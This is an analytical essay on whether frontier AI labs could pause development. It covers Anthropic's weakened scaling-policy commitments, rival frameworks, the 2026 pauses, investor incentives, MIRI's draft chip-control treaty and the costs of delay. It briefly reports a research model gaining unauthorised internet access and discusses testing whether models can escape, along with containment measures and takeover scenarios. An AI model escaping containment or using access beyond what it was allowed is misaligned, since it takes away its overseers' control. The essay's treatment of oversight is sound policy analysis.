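The basic commitment to pause survived until 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it had dropped its promise to plan its finances for a pause, and did not mention this in its changelog. By version 2.2, Anthropic was promising only to rehearse possible pauses and "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about them.

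Anthropic relaxed its rule on insiders about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the stricter safeguards. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but a standard does not tightly bind a company that can lower it just before having to meet it.

A footnote in version 2.2 also reversed Anthropic's 2023 position on competitors. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

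### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company said it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide safeguards "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and added that this situation had not yet arisen.

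Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defined in February as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

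Neither case is likely to apply in a close race that includes a careless company, which is when people worried about AI would most want someone to stop. Anthropic would not have a clear lead, and the careless company would not meet the requirement for strong safeguards.

Anthropic has also moved the threshold itself. In July, it decided not to count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasoned that a steady trend might continue, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is defensible, but the change shows that even the remaining commitments depend on a definition Anthropic can revise.

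Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its tests had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. On biological weapons, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

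In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic's staff had relied on the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) when defending the company. In 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger described its strategy as scaling "only within the confines of the RSP".

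In Anthropic's defence, the policy always allowed amendments, and the company announced this one before any pause was due. Anthropic says the earlier versions also pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it admitted the problem instead.

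But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the lab, and it would hurt because competitors could pull ahead. In 2023 Anthropic foresaw that competition could become an excuse not to stop and ruled it out, but then accepted that excuse before the promise had ever forced it into a long pause. This is strong evidence that a voluntary pledge will not bind a lab under pressure, even when the people who wrote it were sincere.

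### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would have to judge the rival's values and chances, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic.

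OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk was "high" or lower once safeguards were in place, which ruled out the top category, "critical". The April 2025 version kept a rule to halt development at the critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But it let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

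Google DeepMind's commitment was looser from the start. In May 2024 it said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. By 2025 it had added that its use of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three labs now have some form of exception for careless rivals, so if each waits for the others, one reckless company could release them all from their commitments.

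### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

An older dispute is over whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed that it had. The pseudonymous writer Gwern got the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build powerful models for safety research but release only second-best ones, to avoid provoking its rivals to speed up. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX, which was also an early investor, is said to have understood it that way too.

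Anthropic's first two commercial models fitted that description. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, did not, because Anthropic presented it as an advance on the best models available. Some employees later said that holding back had been the company's strategy for a time but never an explicit commitment.

Amodei may have broken a promise, changed his mind, or described a strategy that his listeners mistook for a promise. Without a written record, outsiders can't tell which. Several listeners agree, which makes a simple mishearing less likely but does not show what words he used. At the least, people with money at stake relied on an assurance they had no way to enforce.

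### What would make insiders stop?

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that no particular level of capability would make him stop. Speaking for himself, he said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it was trying to. If an AI might be able to take over and might want to, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. He would ask policy staff and people at other companies whether stopping would lead to regulation or persuade rivals to stop, or whether people would just laugh at the "crazy safety doomers".

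Outside evaluators with good access could probably check part of the first condition. They could test whether a model can escape or carry out major attacks, and read records of its behaviour. They would still disagree about what counts as a sign of malice, as observers did after the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders could not check the second condition, because it depends on a political forecast. A lab unwilling to stop could always conclude that nobody would follow. Yet most of the difficult decisions are likely to fall into this uncertain category, since clear signs of malice from a dangerous AI would make its developers' job easier.

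Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should "basically just unilaterally drop out of the race" and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it publishes. He wrote that he wished he were more confident Anthropic would drop out when it was right to. Readers asked him which conditions would justify leaving, but he did not name any in his essay, so outsiders have nothing yet to check.

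Amodei wrote in his November essay that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the weakest of the three conditions. Someone can believe that safe AI is possible in principle and also that nobody knows how to make the next model safe, which is close to what Hubinger has said about superintelligence. The condition also depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can learn only from them.

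Amodei's condition also reverses the burden of proof. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it should assume alignment might turn out to be extremely hard until it had enough evidence otherwise. Under Amodei's condition, the company continues until it becomes convinced that safe AI is impossible. In July 2025, he said he had seen "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would be impossible to control.

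### The pauses of 2026

Labs have nevertheless stopped some of their work this year. Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in August, and OpenAI described the second in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Nolan (2026) covered Anthropic's delay in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack | Some reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts | Two weeks |
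| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | Training of its next-generation model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to resume. After the second pause, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and had its strongest models continually test the containment. It also built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes are improvements, and the pauses show that a leading lab can interrupt its most valuable work and keep operating.

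There is little sign that rivals gained much. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis still ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the top two models. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, its researchers moved most of the freed computing capacity to other projects. If OpenAI had been two months ahead, an 11-day stop would have reduced its lead by less than a fifth, even if rivals had continued at full speed and OpenAI had made no progress on anything else. A six-month stop would be a much harder test, because on the same assumptions it would erase the lead entirely.

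Both of OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents. A lab that stops after a survivable accident can prevent the next one, but people who fear loss of control worry about an accident that isn't survivable.

Anthropic's delay is more encouraging in that respect, because Amodei described it as a precaution. Nolan reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, away from building models. Those people are expensive and hard to replace, so reassigning them is more convincing evidence of sincerity than a statement would be.

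News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Nolan wrote that it had pushed back training, but two other reports described a delayed release: *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The difference matters because if Anthropic delays only the release, its staff could already be using the more capable model to build the next one, whereas if it delays training, that model does not exist yet.

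Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", Johnson reported. He gave outsiders no measurable standard for judging that progress. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build another, although Amodei suggested the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic has not yet made any of these steps a lasting rule. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time, but on 2 December the company still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy (Anthropic, 2026). In that version, it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even when its firm commitments do not apply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported a separate plan for a policy framework on the speed of development.

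Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term. The pauses of 2026 support that view, because they are good evidence that a lab will accept a short delay but almost no evidence that it would accept falling behind.

### Who would lose money?

Employees with shares in a lab would lose money if it stopped for long. Carlsmith accepts that this conflict of interest is real, especially for leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He decided to take Anthropic's equity, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, but said he might give it up later.

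Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares barely affected their judgement, and that they worried more about the influence of friends, status and a stable job. A critic replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. One argument in favour of equity is that it makes an employee who calls for a costly pause more persuasive to colleagues, because that employee would lose money too.

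Giving the shares to charity does not remove the conflict, because an employee may still want the company to grow so that charities receive more. According to a different employee, who has pledged half of their own shares, Anthropic matches some early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. If one of them had shares worth $10 million and pledged half, charities would receive $20 million with the match. If the match is also in shares and a halt cut the share price by half, charities would lose $10 million.

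Investors have similar incentives and more power. When Amodei considered taking money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, he wrote that the implicit promise of future investment could give investors "some soft power", and that Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for more. Amazon and Google would have reason to object to a long halt, since both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

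Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The base offering was worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That money could help pay for a pause, and it makes Anthropic less dependent on any single backer. But $81 billion is less than a sixth of the $518 billion compute bill in its prospectus. If Anthropic had kept its 2023 promise to arrange its finances around a possible pause, it would presumably have needed contracts that let it cut those payments when training stopped.

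Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after it announced the six-week delay. Investors may have liked the caution, or expected so short a delay to make little difference to profits. The rise shows that a public company can announce a short delay without an immediate fall in its share price, but shareholders would probably react very differently if Anthropic stopped developing frontier models.

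### What the board and the Trust can do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and its stated public benefit. That stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

This status permits a costly halt but does not require one. Courts will generally accept the directors' decision if the directors were informed, had no disqualifying conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of sound judgement could have made. Under Delaware law, owning shares does not by itself count as such a conflict. Directors could therefore defend a long pause as easily as they could defend carrying on. A permanent exit might be harder to defend because the stated purpose includes developing AI.

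Only shareholders can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. Members of the public cannot, even if the company's AI puts them in danger. Shareholders of a private company need at least 2% of the shares to sue, but at a listed one a stake worth $2 million is enough. The listing therefore made it much easier for investors to challenge a halt in court, and easier for worried shareholders to argue that the company should have stopped. Judges would probably defer to the board in both cases.

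The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main defence against pressure from investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they would eventually choose a majority of the board, and those directors could replace a chief executive who refused to stop. But under the same design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

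The Trust has one direct power that could matter a great deal, a veto over some Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of the scaling policy, both the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are already creating the danger. In other cases, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy does not name anyone outside management to decide how heavily a decision depends on that argument. The board must consult the Trust before rewriting the policy but does not need its approval.

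Anthropic could make it harder to abandon a promise to stop by requiring the Trust's consent for any change that weakens the promise. It could also let the Trust order a pause when outside evaluators find that a published condition has been met, and it could negotiate contracts that reduce its compute payments during a pause. Each step would restrict the company somewhat, but the promise would be worth little without such restrictions.

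## How could governments halt every frontier lab at once?

Governments could halt every frontier lab by controlling the advanced chips they all need. Very few companies can make those chips, and running enough of them to train a frontier model takes a large building and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could therefore find most of the world's training capacity without trusting what the labs tell them.

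MIRI, the nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban, has published a full draft treaty for halting every frontier lab at once. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in a coordinated halt. Each state would require the companies in its own territory to shut down.

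### Why chips make a halt possible

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and two or three firms supply most of the high-speed memory. Inspectors at this handful of companies could record nearly every new chip before it reached a data centre. China has its own, smaller chip industry, so it would have to admit inspectors too.

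Chips already in use are harder to track, but large groups are easy to spot. One H100, the Nvidia chip that MIRI uses as its unit of measurement, draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect its power lines, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Since most AI chips are in a small number of big data centres, governments could bring the majority under control quickly, even if the small clusters took years.

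Inspection on this scale has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. But a chip looks the same whether it is running a finished model or training a new one, so inspectors would also have to know what each cluster was doing. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so a site with slow cables could do little except run existing models. Reliable monitoring devices inside the chips would take an estimated two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the sites.

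### What weakens control over chips

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take a hundredth as many in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, which would fit in a small room, need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations but about a week to perform a hundredth of that. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, which alone saved about two years' worth of computation.

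This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. If restrictions slowed the yearly gain from threefold to a hypothetical 1.5-fold, the hundredfold saving would take about 11 years instead of four.

Smuggling is a more immediate problem. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. In about 12 days, a cluster of 100,000 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount at which California's SB 53 starts to apply to a developer. A cluster that big would be hard to hide, but its owners could spread the chips among many small sites. They would then need good methods for training one model across distant locations, and the treaty would ban research into such methods.

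Another weakness of MIRI's draft has grown since it was published. Limits on training are enough only if existing models cannot do much AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that any model could. They warned that if AI automated much of its own development, governments would have to control how people used finished models, which would be more invasive. Now that OpenAI's agents finish many research tasks unaided, a halt would have to cover how labs use their models internally. Inspectors would have to distinguish a model writing a customer's software from one helping to design its successor.

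### The limits in MIRI's draft

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Prohibited above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; needs approval from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>; unrestricted in scale below that |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Prohibited above 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| Chip clusters | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared, monitored site |
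| Register of clusters | Due within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice and approval |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country |
| Leaving the treaty | 12 months' notice |

The main training limit is about a third of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms will get more capability from the same amount of compute. They would allow exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

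A lab wanting to train a model between the two limits would have to submit its code and let officials examine its data. It could use only methods on an approved list and would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, it would have to be switched off.

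The timetable looks optimistic. States would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but in its own implementation plan, MIRI expects the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s to continue for two years.

The research rules would prohibit or control work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

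That is few enough to monitor, but a new idea can come from someone outside the group and may need very little hardware. The transformer experiments needed no more than 64 chips, which together were slower than 16 H100s, so the treaty would not have required anyone to monitor them. The plan therefore needs the research ban, which is also the part governments would find hardest to verify.

### Enforcement and exit

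An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty. It would need consensus to approve an inspection of a suspected site, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but suspicion is much weaker than proof. Either country could also block permanent cuts to the training limits, even though lower limits will be needed if algorithms keep improving. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days.

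If one state suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Penalties would begin with closer monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, states could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, including in countries that had never joined. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but either the United States or China seems unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own soil.

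Governments would also have to respond quickly. A country that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete that 12-day run while other states were still working through sanctions and appeals. Destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories would lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues rejected this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They suggest instead that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters.

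A country could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so withdrawal rules may not stop a determined government.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls against misuse. They also want development to take place in a single, globally monitored project. They think this could take decades, whereas a plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under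 MIRI's version, the halt could end only if the United States and China both agreed, so a dispute between them could prolong it even after scientists were satisfied.

### What would happen to Anthropic and SSI?

Anthropic could stay in business under MIRI's treaty by selling its existing Claude models from monitored data centres. It could not train a successor of similar size, and it could give the existing models only limited further training. The United States and China could also place auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. An American company would find a Chinese government auditor much harder to accept than the METR evaluators Anthropic already admits.

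A halted lab's safety researchers could carry on, but some would need a ruling on whether their work was legal. Alignment research often produces new training methods, which can make a model more useful as well as safer. Training on people's judgements did both, and a strict official would probably have banned it.

The treaty would force SSI to close or completely change its purpose. Its first article forbids anyone to develop superintelligence or try to, and SSI has no product it could keep selling. Unlike the state laws in California and New York, MIRI's rules do not exempt labs without revenue. They would also cover SSI's search for methods that let AI learn from less experience, because such methods could greatly reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system.

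SSI would also be harder to police than Anthropic. Anthropic depends on huge data centres, so inspectors would soon notice if it resumed frontier training. A group of about 50 people could test ideas on a cluster too small to require monitoring, and inspectors might learn of it only from an interview or a whistleblower.

### Could one government do it alone?

A government without a treaty could still close the labs in its own country. The US government could take over privately owned chips if it paid fair compensation. It already restricts the sharing of some technologies with foreigners, and since 1951 it has been able to order inventors to keep sensitive patent applications secret.

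A ban on AI research would be more vulnerable in court. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban violates the right to free speech.

The larger difficulty is foreign competition. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. A national shutdown could therefore give governments time to negotiate a treaty, but it could not replace one for long.

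### Plans to slow down without stopping

People in the industry have proposed milder measures than a full halt. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Better tools for checking what chips are doing would help with both pacing and a full halt, so supporters of either could sign the letter.

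In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps: evaluators inside every frontier lab, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He thought researchers could learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

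It is unclear where that year or two would come from. If MIRI's six-month estimate of the American lead is still roughly right, American companies could slow down by only about six months before a Chinese company overtook them. A longer slowdown would require either a larger lead or a slowdown in China too. Amodei wants both, since his November essay supports coordination with China on safety and continued export controls on chips. Those aims are in tension. MIRI's treaty would let China buy monitored chips as a reward for joining, while Amodei would ask China to cooperate and still refuse to sell it the best chips.

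His November legislative proposals go further than the September plan on domestic law. They would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast labs can use AI to build better AI. They would also let the government block a training run it thought too risky.

| Plan | Does frontier training stop? | Who checks? | What about China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes, everywhere | American and Chinese inspectors, and an international technical body | Runs the treaty jointly with the US |
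| Amodei, September | No, it slows | Evaluators inside each lab | Coordination where possible, with export controls |
| Amodei, November | Only runs that the government blocks | Evaluators, testers and auditors, under a legal duty | The proposed law would not bind it |
| White House Accord | No | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not a party |

In November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on capability. Such limits would address the danger more directly than a cap on compute and would not become outdated as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues would also prefer them in principle. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a lab might discover that a system exceeded the limit only after building it. A compute limit is cruder, but inspectors can apply it before training.

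### Are the labs asking for rules that help themselves?

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an established company was trying to shape regulation to its own advantage. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a new competitor. A limit on the speed of progress would also make the current leaders harder to overtake.

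Critics can find some support in Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but their agreement would show little about whether they are willing to make sacrifices. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products could also break competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. If the companies wrote the limits themselves, they could design them to protect their profits instead of the public.

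Amodei's defenders can reply that a limit on frontier development mostly restricts the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, and would barely affect a start-up that builds products on existing models. A company's self-interest also doesn't show that a rule is bad, since the rule may protect everyone else too. Legislators could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by exempting small developers that stay well below the frontier and leaving decisions to officials with no stake in the companies.

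MIRI sells no AI, but its treaty would unintentionally protect existing models from new competitors. By mid-2025, there were already between 50 and 100 models trained with more compute than the treaty would allow for a new one. Their owners could keep selling them, but no newcomer could legally train a rival of the same size. Some of those models are free to download, which would limit what the owners could charge, but the leading American labs would keep a large advantage for as long as the halt lasted. A government that imposed a halt would probably have to regulate these labs' prices or make them license their models to others.

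### Where governments stand in December 2026

The US government opposes a halt. On 29 September, the day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). He described a race with China in which there would be no second place.

The Accord's name is misleading. Mascellino reports that, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Accord therefore concerns AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. It does not limit how capable a system may become. Companies agree to monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training and to make sure the models do not hack other systems, but they decide for themselves whether to continue.

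Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about 10 people. The signatories left open the possibility of law, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Even if those steps became law, they would improve audits in the United States but would not halt the labs. Mark Zuckerberg, who had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, was willing to sign, which suggests that he did not expect the Accord to slow Meta much.

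Contacts with China have gone slightly further than the Accord in that they involve both governments that a treaty would need. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines among the measures governments could take immediately to prepare for a treaty. They suggest that the two countries later warn each other before large training runs, then test ways of checking chips, and only then accept limits.

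Public pressure for such an agreement is becoming more organised. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international deal to slow AI down. But Trump told reporters that he had been reluctant to cooperate even on the incident channel. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, according to Rugaber and colleagues. His reluctance makes sense if the country that builds superintelligence first can control it. A president who doubted this would have a reason to stop if China verifiably stopped too, as in the stag hunt between two labs. MIRI's inspections would then be worth the loss of secrecy and pride.

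## What would a general halt cost, and could it backfire?

If every frontier lab stopped, some people would die whom advanced AI might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Other critics fear that a halt would let China take the lead, create a dangerously powerful enforcer or make the next advance more sudden.

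### The cost of one year's delay

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year halt would lead to 30 million more deaths, or 0.375% of the 8 billion people now alive. Extinction would kill all 8 billion, so the halt would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.375 percentage points, for example from 20% to about 19.6%. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by 3.75 points.

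Preventing half of all deaths is a generous assumption, at least for the first few years. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to win American or European approval, and he expects AI-designed drugs to overload the system. If drugs would have to wait for approval anyway, discovering them a year later would do less harm. Most proposals would also let doctors and scientists keep using existing models. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggested that narrow systems built for medicine might do a lot for longevity without superintelligence.

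The break-even point also depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 30 million of 8 billion lives | 0.375 points |
| Years of life, if each person saved gains 15 and the average person has 40 left | 450 million of 320 billion years | 0.14 points |
| Very long lives, if AI would prevent nearly all deaths | 60 million of 8 billion long lives | 0.75 points |
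| Future generations as well | A year's risk of some other catastrophe ending civilisation | About 0.1 points |

Counting years of life lowers the figure because most people who die are old. If AI cures ageing, a person who dies just before then loses centuries of life, but extinction would take the same centuries from everyone else, so the length of those lifespans cancels out.

If future generations count, extinction is so much worse that the deaths during a halt hardly affect the result. The main drawback of waiting is then that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end civilisation before superintelligence could help prevent it. Carlsmith uses a rate of 0.1% a year for such risks. All four figures are slightly too high, since AI would save those lives only if it did not cause extinction first. If the risk of extinction is 20%, each figure falls by a fifth.

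Carlsmith thinks a halt could easily reduce the risk enough to justify a few years' delay, though perhaps not decades. He is probably right if the risk is anywhere near 20%, but nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces it. If the research made no progress, even a short halt would lead to deaths without reducing the risk.

A halt would also hurt some people more than others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from early superintelligence and the least to lose. A halt would postpone economic growth, and he lists a recession among its possible effects. But Amodei thinks AI may cause large and lasting job losses and wants governments to slow them to gain time, and a halt would provide some of that time.

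### How long would Bostrom wait?

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching gives a longer expected life at any extinction risk below 97%, because 1,400 multiplied by the chance of survival is then more than 40. This is an argument against a permanent ban, but it has little bearing on a temporary one.

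He then lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Call the yearly death rate m<sub>0</sub> before superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> after it, and call the rate at which the risk falls r. His formula implies that people should wait until the extinction risk has dropped to:

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

Bostrom assumes that people face a 2.5% annual risk of death before superintelligence and about 0.07% after a successful launch. If the risk that launching it would kill everyone falls by a tenth each year, people should launch once that risk is down to 18.6%. Starting from 20%, that would take about eight months.

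The result is very sensitive to the death rate. At 2.5%, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose that rate because, if it stayed constant, people would live another 40 years on average. But most people die old, so far fewer will die in the next few years than it implies. Carlsmith also thinks the figure is too high. With the actual rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 6%. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the wait would still be roughly a decade rather than months.

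In his more detailed models, Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after artificial general intelligence is built, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

These models count only people alive now. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considered humanity as a whole and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. That risk is much lower than 18.6%.

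In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The description is only partly fair, because Bostrom does recommend a pause, though a late one. If the labs are now close to general intelligence, his paper supports a short halt fairly soon.

### Would China take the lead?

Amodei makes this objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make an authoritarian government's repression permanent. Carlsmith shares that fear and thinks some safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss it.

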